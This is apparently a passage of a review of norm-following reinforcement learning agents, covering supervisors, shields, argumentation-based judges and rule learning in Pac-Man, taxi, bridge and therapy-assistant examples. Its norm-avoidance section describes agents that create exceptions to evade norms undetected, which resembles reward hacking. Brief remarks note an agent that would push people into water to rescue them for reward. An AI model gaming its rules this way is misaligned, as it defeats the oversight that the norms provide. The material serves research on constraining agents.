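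Every version eliminated at least about 97% of the violations. The supervised agents scored roughly 330 points less than the agent without norms, which is almost exactly what the missing ghosts were worth, so obeying the norm hardly affected the rest of their play. The agent with both training and a supervisor ate half as many ghosts as the one with only the supervisor, which is probably a real difference. The gap between 43 and 31 could easily be due to chance, but Hatschka and colleagues' supervisor was clearly faster, with an average running time of 6.7 seconds instead of 10.1.

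In a "vegetarian" version, Pac-Man may eat the orange ghost but not the blue one. The original supervisor let him eat 10 blue ghosts in 1,000 games, while the answer-set version let him eat one. But he won 90.6% of games with the answer-set version and 94.0% with the original. Hatschka and colleagues say this is probably because their Pac-Man loses rather than eat a ghost. Neufeld and colleagues had earlier used their supervisor's log to identify the situations that led to violations, and wrote extra norms against them. With these norms, Pac-Man complied fully.

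Hatschka and colleagues also tried a more complicated "weak vegan" code. Pac-Man must never eat the blue ghost, must not eat the orange one unless he has already eaten a ghost, and must pause for one move after eating any ghost. Over 1,000 games, he ate 2 blue and 43 orange ghosts and won 89.9% of the games.

A much smaller maze, with one ghost and 11 food pellets, showed the weakness of filtering an agent that has learned without norms:

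| Version | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 68.5% | 442 | 851 |
| Supervisor only | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Trained on compliance | 82.0% | 434 | 142 |
| Both | 86.3% | 448 | 1 |

The supervisor alone prevented every violation but made Pac-Man play very badly, presumably because he kept following plans that involved eating the ghost and the supervisor kept blocking them. Training alone gave him better plans but left 142 violations. With both, he won the most games, had the highest average score and committed only one violation. Neufeld concludes that the two methods should be used together.

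In the small maze, the weighted sum and the lexicographic method led to the same behaviour. In the large maze, the lexicographic Pac-Man never left his starting position, where he had no chance of eating a ghost. Staying there was perfect compliance, and it shows what can happen when avoiding violations takes absolute priority.

Neufeld also gave Pac-Man permission to eat the blue ghost. The theorem prover stopped issuing penalties for it, but the agent trained on compliance continued to avoid both ghosts, which a reader could not have known from the norms alone. In the large maze, the learned model used a short list of features to describe the game. One of them counted nearby ghosts regardless of colour, so the model could not distinguish the blue ghost from the orange one. When Neufeld gave each ghost a separate feature, the agent ate 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones in 1,000 games.

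### A taxi in a hurricane

The newest version of the supervisor also explains its choices. *Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) tests it on a simulated taxi in a town where rain can develop into a hurricane. A taxi with a passenger must be at the destination. It can't be there the moment the passenger gets in, so a contrary-to-duty obligation requires it to at least head there. In a hurricane, the taxi must be at a safe place or, failing that, head towards one. The program counts the obligations each possible action would leave unfulfilled and permits only the actions with the lowest count.

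If a hurricane arrives while the taxi is carrying a passenger, the hotel may be to the east and the shelter to the west. Driving in either direction then breaks three duties, because the taxi is not yet safe, is not at the hotel, and is not heading for one of the two. The designers ranked safety above duty to the passenger, so the taxi drives west. When the passenger asks why it is going the wrong way, the program can list the steps: there is a hurricane, a hurricane counts as an emergency, in an emergency the taxi must be somewhere safe, it isn't, so it must head for safety, and west leads to the shelter. It also lists the duties that the taxi broke and compares them with those that driving east would have broken.

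Neufeld and van Berkel report averages over 100 episodes, after two million training steps:

| | Without the supervisor | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers delivered | 98% | 55% |
| Not at a safe place in an emergency | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| Not heading for safety | 7.0 | 0 |
| Not at the destination | 2.7 | 6.2 |
| Not heading for the destination | 0.4 | 0 |

The taxi fulfilled both duties to head somewhere, which it could always do. But it delivered far fewer passengers, because it sometimes waited at a safe place until time ran out. Passengers also seem to have spent longer in the taxi, which would explain why violations of the duty to be at the destination more than doubled. Total violations fell only from about 20 to 14 per episode, though many of the remaining ones were unavoidable, since the taxi violates the duty to be somewhere on every step of the way there.

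### Letting stakeholders argue about a norm

All these norms came from a single author. In practice, a taxi company, the police and a city council may disagree about when a norm has exceptions. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) proposes a system for such disputes, π-NoCCHIO, which combines Neufeld's two estimates with ideas from two earlier designs.

Jiminy is a moral advisor for situations where stakeholders, such as the manufacturer of a smart home, can't be consulted on every decision. Each stakeholder has an "avatar", a set of rules that produces arguments on that stakeholder's behalf. Jiminy first checks whether the arguments settle the matter. If they don't, it combines the stakeholders' norms, and if that also fails, it decides whose view takes precedence. Jiminy gives its advice before the agent acts and can't learn from how the action turned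 out.

The other is AJAR, which Alcaraz had developed with colleagues and which judges actions after the agent takes them. It has one judge for each moral value, such as environmental sustainability. Each judge evaluates the arguments that apply to an action, then scores the action by the share of surviving arguments that favour it, or one half if none survive on either side. AJAR combines these scores with the task reward into a single number, so a high enough task reward can outweigh a moral failure. The judges also have no access to each other's arguments.

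In π-NoCCHIO, the stakeholders argue about whether a norm applies in the current state, and a judge then checks whether the agent has broken it. Suppose that an automated taxi has stopped on a city street next to a nearly empty car park. The norm is that vehicles must not stop on the road. Three arguments are relevant:

- N: stopping on the road is forbidden.
- T: this vehicle is a taxi. The taxi company uses this argument to attack N, because taxis have to let people in and out.
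- P: there is a parking place nearby. The police use this argument to attack T.

The judge accepts every argument that has no remaining attackers, rejects whatever the accepted arguments attack, and repeats this until nothing changes. No argument attacks P, so the judge accepts it and rejects T. N then has no remaining attackers, so the norm applies. The taxi has stopped, and the judge sends it a violation signal of −1. Without the car park, T would have survived and defeated N, and the signal would have been 0.

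If two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the stakeholders can decide between them. If it is still undecided whether the norm applies, the judge treats it as not applying. This default favors the agent, which may be reasonable for a parking norm but seems wrong for a norm that protects people from injury.

### One decision in numbers

The judge considers only what actually happened, so it doesn't have to estimate risks. The agent learns them from repeated experience. After each action, it adjusts its estimate of future violations:

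new Q_V(s, a) = Q_V(s, a) + α × [v + γ × (best Q_V in the next state) − Q_V(s, a)]

Here v is the judge's signal, α is the learning rate and γ reduces the importance of later violations. With α = 0.05 and an initial estimate of 0, one violation lowers the estimate to −0.05 if the agent expects none afterwards. If an action leads to a violation one time in five, its estimate settles around −0.2.

After training, suppose that a customer is waiting by the road, close to the car park, and that the speed limit is 50 km/h. Alcaraz gives these illustrative values:

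| Action | Q_R (task) | Q_V (violations) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | −1 |
| Drive to the car park at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive to the car park at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive to the car park at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |

The agent chooses by δ-lexicographic selection, where δ is a margin of tolerance:

1. Find the best Q_V, here 0, and keep every action whose Q_V is at least 0 − δ.
2. Among those, choose the action with the highest Q_R.

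With δ = 0, the taxi can choose only the two legal speeds, and it drives at 50 km/h. With δ = 1, it can choose any of the four actions, and it stops on the road. With δ = 0.3, it drives at 50 km/h again, but it would stop on the road if stopping broke the norm only one time in five.

Alcaraz introduces the margin partly because learned estimates are never exact. With δ = 0, the agent would reject a much better action because of a difference of 0.001 that might be an error. But the margin applies separately in every state. The formula above estimates future violations on the assumption that the agent will behave as well as possible from the next step onwards, so the agent can make a small concession at every step and end up with many violations. The same problem arises with a thousand manoeuvres that each carry an acceptable risk.

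### What the taxi learned

Alcaraz tested π-NoCCHIO on a 10-by-10 grid with roads, pavements and walls. The taxi had to collect a passenger and deliver them to a building for 100 points. One passenger waited on the road, where stopping was illegal, and another at a parking place, which cost 5 points more. The other two norms forbade driving on the pavement and speeding. After two million learning steps, which took about ten minutes on a laptop, Alcaraz observed how each trained agent behaved in four versions of the task:

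- In the basic version, the taxi committed no violations and scored 77 points, out of a possible 79 for a law-abiding taxi.
- When time cost nothing until the passenger was in the taxi, it got the best possible score of 140.5, again without a violation.
- When a simulated human operator sometimes cancelled the exceptions to the speed limit, the taxi obeyed the operator.
- When a single pavement tile offered a shortcut, an agent with δ = 0 avoided it, and an agent with δ = 1 took it and scored more at the cost of one violation.

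These results show that the parts work together on a small grid. Alcaraz compared π-NoCCHIO only with its own variants, so the results don't show whether arguing stakeholders produce better behaviour than a single list of norms.

After training, the avatars can be removed, which keeps a company's reasoning private. Investigators could reconnect them after an accident to see which norms applied. But without the avatars, the taxi drives on learned estimates alone, and no symbolic reasoner checks its actions. Under similar conditions in the small maze, Neufeld's Pac-Man ate 142 ghosts in 1,000 games, compared with one ghost when the supervisor remained in place.

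### Learning the exceptions from data

Someone still has to write the arguments. Alcaraz proposes an algorithm called ARIA that extracts them from records of decisions. It starts with a single argument for a decision, such as "this car is a very good buy". The other arguments are simple facts from the data, such as "five or more seats". ARIA then searches for a graph of attacks between these arguments that reproduces the recorded decisions. At each step, it adds or removes one attack, and it explores the most promising graphs first. It ranks graphs by fewest mistakes, then by fewest attacks.

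Alcaraz trained ARIA, whose model people can read as a diagram, on 70% of each of six standard data sets and tested it on the rest. Its mean accuracy over ten runs was 91.5%. A support vector machine, a common method whose decisions are harder to read, averaged about 89.5% on the same data. ARIA's lead comes entirely from one set of heart disease records, on which it scored 79.3% and the support vector machine 57.8%. On the other five sets, ARIA was slightly less accurate, averaging about 94% against about 96%.

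The six data sets cover subjects such as congressional votes, flowers and wine, and none contains norms. A seventh comes closer, with 200 cases from the Moral Machine experiment, a website that asked people whom an automated car should spare. ARIA reached 98.4% accuracy on the test cases. In one case, the car could spare two people crossing legally or five crossing illegally, and the graph supported sparing the two. Its explanation was that the two were crossing legally and that the number of children was the same either way.

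Alcaraz wrote the taxi's arguments by hand and tested ARIA separately, so nobody has yet shown that an agent can learn safely from extracted exceptions. One danger is that ARIA would learn from what people do, so if taxi drivers often stop illegally when it rains, "it is raining" could become an exception to the norm.

### Norm avoidance

In the second version of the taxi task, the taxi got a perfect score by learning to wait until evening, pick up the passenger and speed to the building. It was allowed to speed if it was late, and it counted as late if it had a passenger in the evening. There was no penalty for waiting while the taxi was empty. The taxi broke no norm, and it gained only about four points.

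In what Alcaraz calls norm avoidance, an agent arranges matters so that a norm no longer applies, and then does what the norm was meant to prevent. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, for example, some people apparently adopted dogs because dog owners were allowed out for walks. Alcaraz also describes a Pac-Man who may eat an orange ghost only in self-defence, when it is right next to him. Since ghosts are worth points, he has a reason to move next to one so that he is allowed to eat it.

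The behaviour resembles reward hacking, but the agent exploits an exception in the norms instead of a flaw in the reward. It violates no norms, so a supervisor can't catch it by checking for violations. Neufeld had already noticed a related gap in 2022. The theorem prover treats a parent who speeds to get a dying child to hospital the same as an agent that has caused its own emergency, although the parent deserves no penalty and the agent perhaps does.

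Exceptions exist for good reasons, so the definition has to leave room for honest use. Alcaraz offers two excuses for an agent that does what a suspended norm forbids:

- Something else caused the exception, and the agent had no fully compliant way to reach its goal.
- The agent caused the exception while taking a compliant route to a goal, and it could not have reached that goal compliantly without causing it.

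Taken literally, Alcaraz's definition requires both excuses. A car that drives on the pavement because the road is completely blocked would then be guilty even if it had no other route. Alcaraz counts this as correct behaviour, so the definition makes sense only if one excuse is enough.

To discourage norm avoidance, Alcaraz has the agent learn more estimates and ranks them by priority. The agent first tries to avoid outright violations, then to avoid forbidden behaviour under exceptions that it created itself. In the fuller versions, it next tries to reach goals and avoid forbidden behaviour under any exception. Reward comes last. For example, suppose a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is late. It could wait at a stop to pick up more passengers and then speed. But waiting makes the exception more likely than leaving on time does, so the agent is responsible for the exception,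 and speeding afterwards counts against the agent. The tram therefore leaves on time.

An agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one of six small test cases. The simplest version of the remedy succeeded in four, and the fullest in all six. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because Alcaraz built the cases from the same distinctions as the definition, and the outcome of every action was certain. When outcomes are uncertain, the test of responsibility looks too strict. It counts an agent as responsible if any other available action would have made the exception even slightly less likely, so a tram that slows down for a puddle could be to blame for being late. Errors in the learned estimates could have the same effect. The remedy also considers only exceptions that an agent creates for itself, and Alcaraz warns that two agents could create them for each other.

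## Learning which reasons outweigh others: the reason-based agent and the therapy assistant

The designers of the Pac-Man and taxi systems wrote the norms in advance, and usually also decided which norm gives way in a conflict. A group centred on the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence wants agents to learn both the norms and their priorities from criticism. A critic watches the agent, objects when it does wrong and gives a reason, and the agent turns the objection into a rule. The group has tested this in small grid worlds, with a program as the critic. It has also designed a more general system, GRACE, which it illustrates with an imaginary therapy assistant but has not yet evaluated.

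### Reasons that hold unless something defeats them

Suppose you have promised to meet Emma for lunch, and on the way you see your friend Max drowning in a canal. Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, use this case to ask how reasons determine what you ought to do. Your promise is a reason to go to lunch, and Max's danger is a reason to rescue him. You can't do both, and you ought to rescue Max. The promise is still a reason, though, so if Max climbs out by himself, you should go to lunch.

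Horty (2012) makes this precise with default logic, which comes from computer science. A default is a defeasible rule of the form X → Y, where X is the reason and Y is what it supports. A default theory ⟨W, D, <⟩ contains the known facts W, the defaults D and a priority order <. For Max and Emma:

- W: you promised, Max is drowning, and you can't both have lunch and rescue him.
- D: δ₁ = promise → lunch, and δ₂ = drowning → rescue.
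- Priority: δ₁ < δ₂, so the rescue comes first in a conflict.

To find out what you ought to do, take a set S of defaults that you might act on and test it. A default is binding, relative to S, if it meets three conditions:

- It is triggered, meaning that its reason follows from W and the conclusions of S.
- It is not conflicted, meaning that W and the conclusions of S don't rule out its own conclusion.
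- It is not defeated, meaning that no triggered default with higher priority rules out its conclusion.

S passes the test if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding relative to S. Horty calls such a set a proper scenario. {δ₁} fails because δ₂ defeats δ₁, and {δ₁, δ₂} fails because the two conclusions can't both hold. The empty set fails because it leaves out δ₂, which is binding. Only {δ₂} passes, so you ought to rescue Max. Without the priority, {δ₁} would pass as well, and the logic would leave the choice open.

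A reason can also lose its force when there is no reason for the opposite conclusion. Suppose Eric tells you that Tweety is a bird, and then Rachael tells you that Eric can't tell birds from other objects. Rachael hasn't given you a reason to think Tweety is not a bird, but you can no longer rely on Eric. Nair and Horty call this undercutting, and they use it to argue that reasons are not simply weights on a scale. The agents described below use only the ranked version of Horty's logic, which has no undercutting.

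### From no rules to two rules and a ranking

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) applies this logic to an agent that delivers packages across a river, which it can cross only by a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent walks into someone on the bridge, that person falls in too.

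The agent starts with no rules and no priorities, and repeats these steps:

1. It receives the morally relevant facts, such as "someone is in the water", as labels from the simulation.
2. It works out which duties conflict. Each duty allows certain next moves, and two duties conflict if there is no move that both allow.
3. It computes the proper scenarios and, if there are several, picks one at random.
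4. It makes a move that fits every duty in that scenario.
5. If a "moral judge" objects, the agent receives a pair consisting of the duty it should have followed and the reason for it. It adds the corresponding rule and ranks it above every rule in the scenario it had chosen.

Suppose someone is in the water. The agent has no rules yet, so it continues its delivery. The judge objects that it should have rescued the person because they were drowning, and the agent adds the rule δ₂ (in water → rescue). The agent was not following any rule when the judge objected, so it does not need to rank δ₂ against another rule. It learns δ₁ (on bridge → do not push) in the same way.

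Later, one person is drowning on the far side while another is on the bridge, directly in the agent's way. To reach the drowning person, the agent must move down, the only move that δ₁ forbids. The duties conflict, and without a ranking both {δ₁} and {δ₂} are proper scenarios. The agent happens to pick {δ₁} and steps to the left. The judge objects again with the pair (rescue, in water). The agent already has that rule, so it only adds the priority δ₁ < δ₂. In the same situation it will now always go to the rescue, even if it pushes someone off the bridge on the way.

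A judge with the opposite view could have taught the opposite ranking just as easily.

### Results on the bridge

Baum and colleagues did not test their design, but Lisa Dargasz did in her master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. Rules determine which duty applies, and three separately trained neural networks handle the agent's task and duties. One delivers the package. A second takes full control when the agent has a duty to rescue someone. The third estimates which moves would push a person off the bridge, and a shield blocks those moves when the duty not to push applies. This agent can interrupt its task to help someone, whereas a normative supervisor only restricts how an agent pursues its task.

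The judge was a program with a fixed ranking that put rescuing first. After 100 episodes of feedback, the agent had learned both rules and the ranking. It then delivered its package in all 1,000 episodes of each test below.

| Test | Episodes with someone in the water | Rescues | People pushed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small map, nothing random in the rules of the world | 631 | 631 | 44 |
| Larger map, three bridges | 577 | 568 | 40 |
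| Starts in the dilemma, 10% chance of drowning per step | 1,000 | 761 | 456 |
| Starts in the dilemma, 11% chance | 1,000 | 719 | 458 |
| Starts in the dilemma, 30% chance | 1,000 | 413 | 450 |

In the first two tests, the agent pushed people as many times as it detected conflicts, so it apparently pushed them only when its ranking required it. In the last three, a collision had a 50% chance of knocking the person into the water.

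Dargasz also trained an ordinary agent with a single reward that combined delivering, rescuing and not pushing. On the small map, it rescued someone in all 874 episodes in which anyone fell in, and it never pushed anybody. It had learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. It had also learned where people fall in, and waited there.

Dargasz considers this overfitting, meaning that the agent relied on quirks of one simulated world that would not hold elsewhere. That seems right about the waiting place, but letting someone get off a bridge before crossing it is hardly a quirk, and a person would at least consider it. The harder tests also could not compare the two agents fairly, because the method for setting the combined reward does not work in worlds with chance events and ran past a two-hour limit on the larger map.

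The reason-based agent did have a practical advantage when its environment changed. After Dargasz moved the dangerous spot, it succeeded in only 99 of 396 episodes, but replacing the rescue network alone fixed this. The ordinary agent had to be retrained from scratch.

A more worrying weakness appeared when Dargasz trained the agent in a world where a person permanently blocked the left bridge, then moved that person to the right bridge. The agent pushed people off in 438 of 1,000 episodes without detecting any conflict. The duty not to push does not help if the network behind the shield has not learned that crossing this bridge is dangerous, and reading the agent's rules alone would not have revealed the problem.

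These networks do not learn from the judge's criticism either. The judge required the agent to keep off the bridge whenever someone was on it, but the network had learned from rewards that only an actual push was bad. So the judge kept criticizing an agent that already had the right rule, and its criticism did not change the agent's behavior. The rewards also need care because, as Dargasz points out, a network rewarded for each person it rescues would probably learn to push people in so that it could pull them out again.

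### The missing probabilities

The agent neglects consequences and their probabilities, a limitation acknowledged in the thesis. For example, the fact "someone is in the water" triggers the same duty with the same priority whether the person can survive for an hour or only a few seconds.

Dargasz defends this in two ways. First, the agent's behaviour is stable. An agent that maximises reward might suddenly switch from waiting to pushing when the chance of drowning rises from 10% to 11%, although nobody thinks that difference matters morally. Second, the judge was assumed not to know how quickly people drown or how often a collision sends someone into the water. Hurrying is a reasonable policy if you see a person drowning and don't know how long they have left.

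The results weaken the second defence. With a 10% chance of drowning, waiting one step would reduce the chance of a successful rescue by about a tenth. If one step is enough for the bridge to clear, as it was in the version without chance events, waiting would have led to roughly 76 fewer rescues out of 761 and prevented all 456 pushes. With a 30% chance of drowning, it would have led to about 124 fewer rescues and prevented 450 pushes. Whether waiting is better in either case depends on how many of the pushed people drown, which the published totals don't show. A judge who had these figures would want to consider that question, but the agent has no way to represent it.

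Dargasz discusses two remedies in the thesis but has implemented neither. In one, the agent would count a duty as fulfilled once its expected success exceeds a threshold, so waiting and then rescuing would satisfy both duties. Dargasz notes that this would make the explanation misleading, because the agent would report that it was fulfilling its duty to rescue while it stood still.

The other remedy makes the ranking itself depend on expected outcomes. This uses a version of Horty's logic, already set out in *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), in which defaults can support conclusions about the priority of other defaults. For the bridge, the rules would be roughly these:

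- If some move pushes nobody and keeps the expected success of the rescue above a threshold τ, then not pushing comes first.
- Otherwise, rescuing comes first.

Suppose τ = 0.5 and expected success is a probability. If the chance of drowning is 10%, the rescue has about a 68% chance of success if the agent waits, so it waits. If the chance of drowning is 30%, waiting lowers the chance of success to about 29%, so the agent pushes its way through. Unlike the first remedy, this one keeps the threshold in a readable rule.

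The rule has an odd result when a rescue is nearly hopeless. If people had a 90% chance of drowning at each step, the agent would almost certainly arrive too late even if it hurried. The chance of success after waiting would still fall below the threshold, so the agent would push someone off the bridge for almost no benefit. A better rule would compare the chance of success with and without waiting, and put rescuing first only if hurrying makes a large enough difference.

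### GRACE and the therapy assistant

GRACE, the system that Jahn and colleagues propose, generalises this design so that it can surround almost any existing agent, including a language model. It has three modules:

- The Moral Module uses ranked defaults to derive which types of action are permitted, such as "report the danger".
- The decision module contains the original agent and picks a concrete action, such as dialling a particular number.
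- The Guard checks whether the concrete action belongs to a permitted type and blocks it if it doesn't.

A Moral Advisor, who could be a person, a committee or another system, plays the same role as the judge on the bridge.

Separating types of action from concrete actions is sensible, since people have moral reasons to protect someone's privacy, not to produce a particular string of words. But it makes the Guard's job difficult, because the Guard has to decide whether a single step, such as a phone call, will turn out to be part of "reporting the danger". In an unpredictable world, it may only be able to estimate this.

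Jahn and colleagues explain the system with an invented therapy assistant, and stress that they aren't recommending the hasty use of AI in therapy. The assistant begins with two rules:

- Privacy: private information x → protect x
- Wishes: the patient expresses wish x → follow x

The rule about wishes has priority over the privacy rule. A depressed patient then writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The privacy rule applies because the patient's location is private, but the rule about wishes doesn't, because the message contains no request. The Moral Module permits only "protect the location", which prevents the assistant from telling an emergency service where to go. The decision module therefore does nothing, and the Guard approves because doing nothing reveals no private information.

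The Moral Advisor objects that the assistant should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable. The Moral Module checks whether the mistake came from its own rules or from another module. It finds that reporting was not among the permitted types, so it adds a rule and ranks it above privacy:

- Reporting: harm x is foreseeable → report x

If the patient sends the same message again, the assistant must now report the danger. If the patient also asks it not to intervene, all three rules apply. Reporting still outweighs privacy, but it conflicts with the patient's wish, and neither of those two rules has priority over the other. The Moral Module therefore permits both "report the danger" and "follow the wish", and the decision module chooses between them. In the paper's example, it chooses to make a call because this also fits its goal of providing good therapy. The Guard would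 block the call if the number didn't belong to an emergency service.

None of this has happened in a test. Jahn and colleagues mention two demonstration programs from January 2026, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. They say these show the approach is feasible, but they report no results from either. They are still developing a full version and plan to measure how much the moral guidance reduces performance, how reliably the agent follows its rules, and how well the system learns from real human overseers.

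### Who decides when the rules run out

Jahn and colleagues present the last step as an advantage. The decision module can estimate how likely the patient is to come to harm and whether an intervention would succeed, which the ranked rules can't do. A learned model could use the patient's history, tone and earlier messages. This is much better than choosing at random, as the agent on the bridge would have done.

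But GRACE was designed to keep moral limits separate from the pursuit of a goal, and here the component that pursues the goal settles the moral question. If its goal were to keep patients satisfied or to keep them using the service, it could follow the patient's wish for that reason alone, and the Guard would approve. The Moral Module could show that both options were permitted, but not why the assistant chose one. The patient's added request also turns a duty to report into an option, and someone determined to hurt themselves may be especially likely to make such a request.

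The feedback process might not close this gap. If the assistant follows the wish and the Moral Advisor objects, the Moral Module will learn to rank reporting above wishes. If the assistant happens to report the danger, the Advisor has nothing to object to, so the two rules stay unranked and no rule requires the assistant to report the next time.

It seems better to have the learned model estimate the risk and a readable rule determine what follows from the estimate. For example, reporting could outrank wishes whenever the estimated chance of serious harm is above 5%. People would disagree about the figure, but they could see it and change it. The learned model already makes this kind of decision, since the reporting rule applies only if some component classifies the harm as foreseeable. That classification turns an estimate of risk into a yes or a no before the rules are applied.

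Undercutting offers another way to handle the case. A clinician might say that a wish not to be helped carries no weight during an acute crisis, because it may not reflect what the patient wants in general. A rule that safety always outranks wishes would also affect a patient who calmly refuses a treatment. A more complete version of Horty's logic could distinguish undercutting from outranking, but a fixed ranking can't.

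The way GRACE passes on its conclusions also causes problems. In the last case, the reporting rule defeats the privacy rule whether or not the assistant reports anything, so an assistant that decides to respect the patient's wish is still no longer required to keep the location private. Under Jahn and colleagues' definition, an action passes the Guard's check if it fits at least one permitted type. Suppose a patient mentions a private diagnosis and asks not to talk about their family. Both rules apply and they don't conflict, but a reply that avoids the family and reveals the diagnosis to someone else would pass. The agent on the bridge avoids this mistake because its moves must fit every duty in the scenario it has chosen. GRACE could do the same by passing on sets of duties that must be fulfilled together.

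### Whether criticism produces good reasons

Dargasz argues that the agent's actions are morally justifiable if it has learned "sound normative reasoning", but accepts that nobody can conclusively settle what is sound without knowing the moral truth. In practice, whether the agent's reasoning is sound depends on the judge. Dargasz warns against simply using public opinion, and suggests involving ethicists and starting with a few widely accepted rules. Initial rules seem essential for an agent like the therapy assistant, which learned to report danger only after it had failed to do so.

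The tests on the bridge show that the agent can copy a ranking that a programmer wrote into the judge. They can't show that the ranking is good, or that the method works with people, who are less consistent. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to later research. Suppose one judge teaches the agent that the duty to rescue outranks the duty not to push, and another later teaches it the reverse. The agent keeps both priorities, because nothing in the published procedure removes an old one or checks for a contradiction. Each rule defeats the other, so the empty set passes Horty's test and neither duty binds. If one person were drowning and another were on the bridge, the agent would deliver its package.

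Even a perfectly consistent judge can cause this. For example, an imaginary street robot might have a judge that ranks getting help for an injured person first, staying quiet at night second, and playing music on request third. The robot has so far learned the rules about help and music, but no ranking.

1. One night, someone is hurt and a child asks for music. The robot calls for help by radio and plays a song. The judge objects that it should have been quiet because it was night. The robot adds the rule about quiet and ranks it above both rules it had been following, so quiet now outranks music, which is correct, and also outranks getting help, which the judge never said.
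2. On another night, someone is hurt and the radio is broken, so only the siren could bring help. The robot stays quiet. The judge objects, and the robot ranks help above quiet.

The rules about help and quiet now each outrank the other, so neither binds when they conflict. A third objection from the judge wouldn't remove the contradiction. The robot already has the rule about help and wasn't following the rule about quiet, so it has nothing to rank below help. The contradiction arises because the procedure ranks a new rule above every rule the agent was following, including those unrelated to the mistake. Ranking it only above the rules it conflicts with would prevent the contradiction in this example, but it wouldn't help when judges really disagree.

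Reasons can also combine. A missed appointment or a worrying message alone may not outweigh a patient's wish for privacy, but the two together might. In a ranked list, no number of lower rules can defeat a higher one. Nair and Horty list the combination of reasons among the problems that existing theories, including Horty's, ignore or handle inadequately.

A rule in GRACE can have several facts in its premise, so a designer could add "missed appointment and worrying message → contact the family" and give it a high priority. But ten possible warning signs have 1,013 combinations of two or more, and an advisor would have to correct a separate mistake for each one that matters. The judge on the bridge is even more limited, because it can give only one fact as its reason. If the therapy assistant ignored both warning signs, the judge could cite only one of them. The assistant might then learn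 that a missed appointment alone overrides a patient's privacy, and start calling the families of people who had just forgotten to come.

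## Stag hunts and public goods: probabilistic rules for several learning agents

The therapy assistant's rule about reporting danger could apply only after some component had converted a risk estimate into a yes or no. A probabilistic logic shield keeps the estimate as a number and uses it in calculations based on the rules. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) introduced the shield for a single agent. *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chatterji and Acar, 2024) extended it to agents that learn side by side. Both groups tested their agents only in simple simulated games.

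### Making dangerous actions less likely

Yang and colleagues write their rules in ProbLog, a programming language that can attach a probability to a fact or a rule. One of their examples is a car that may have an obstacle ahead:

- With probability 0.8, there is an obstacle in front.
- If there is an obstacle in front and the car accelerates, it crashes with probability 0.9.
- The car is safe if it does not crash.

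A neural network supplies the 0.8 from sensor data, and a person writes the rest. Accelerating leads to a crash with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so it is safe with probability 0.28. ProbLog calculates this probability, P(safe | s, a), for every action a in the current state s.

The learned policy gives each action a probability π(a | s) instead of picking one outright. The shield multiplies that probability by the action's safety and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

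π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s)

The denominator is the overall safety of the original policy, which is the sum of π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) over all actions. Take two equally likely actions:

| Action | Original probability | Safety | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.55 = 0.18 |

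Overall safety rises from 0.55 to 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2, or about 0.77.

Reweighting can't lower this number, because actions that are safer than average gain probability and less safe ones lose it. If p is the safety of an action drawn from the original policy and E is the average, safety changes from E[p] to E[p²] / E[p]. The difference is (E[p²] − E[p]²) / E[p], which is the variance of p divided by its average, and a variance can't be negative. In the example the variance is 0.1225, so the gain is 0.1225 / 0.55, or about 0.22.

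Under the same formula, the shield sometimes changes the policy very little. If every action is equally dangerous, the variance is zero and the policy stays the same. The agent can also still take any action whose probability of being safe is above zero. Action B is unsafe 80% of the time, yet the agent chooses it 18% of the time. If the learned policy had put 99% on B and 1% on a perfectly safe alternative, the agent would still choose B 95% of the time after reweighting. At the kerb, braking avoids an injury 80% of the time and entering the cycle lane does so 98% of the time. A delivery robot that was equally likely to choose either before reweighting would still brake 45% of the time afterwards.

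Yang and colleagues therefore add a penalty during training, equal to a weight α times the negative log of the shielded policy's safety. The penalty is zero for a perfectly safe policy, about 0.26α for the policy with safety 0.77, and about 1.4α for the one that keeps choosing B. Since ProbLog calculates the safety of every available action, the agent can learn to avoid a dangerous one without first trying it.

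### Fires, ghosts and wet-weather sensors

Yang and colleagues tested the shield in three games, each with an easier and a harder version. In Stars, the agent collects stars and avoids fires. In their version of Pac-Man, the fires move. In Car Racing, a car has to stay off the grass. Neural networks identified the relevant facts from images with over 99% accuracy. The researchers compared their shield with a rejecting shield, which rounds each sensor reading to a yes or a no and blocks any action that looks unsafe as a result. They also tested a version of the rejecting shield that occasionally let any action through.

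The table gives the violations that actually happened during 600,000 training steps with these noisy sensors. Each figure is an average of five runs, on a scale the researchers set separately for each version of a game.

| Game | No shield | Rejecting shield | Rejecting, with random exceptions | Probabilistic shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, easier | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Stars, harder | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
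| Pac-Man, easier | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Pac-Man, harder | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Car Racing, easier | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Car Racing, harder | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.17 |

The probabilistic shield clearly did best in Car Racing and the harder Stars game, and on average its agents earned slightly more reward than the unshielded ones. In Pac-Man it was only slightly better than the rejecting shield with random exceptions. Its 0.65 in the easier version still amounts to about 4,500 violations.

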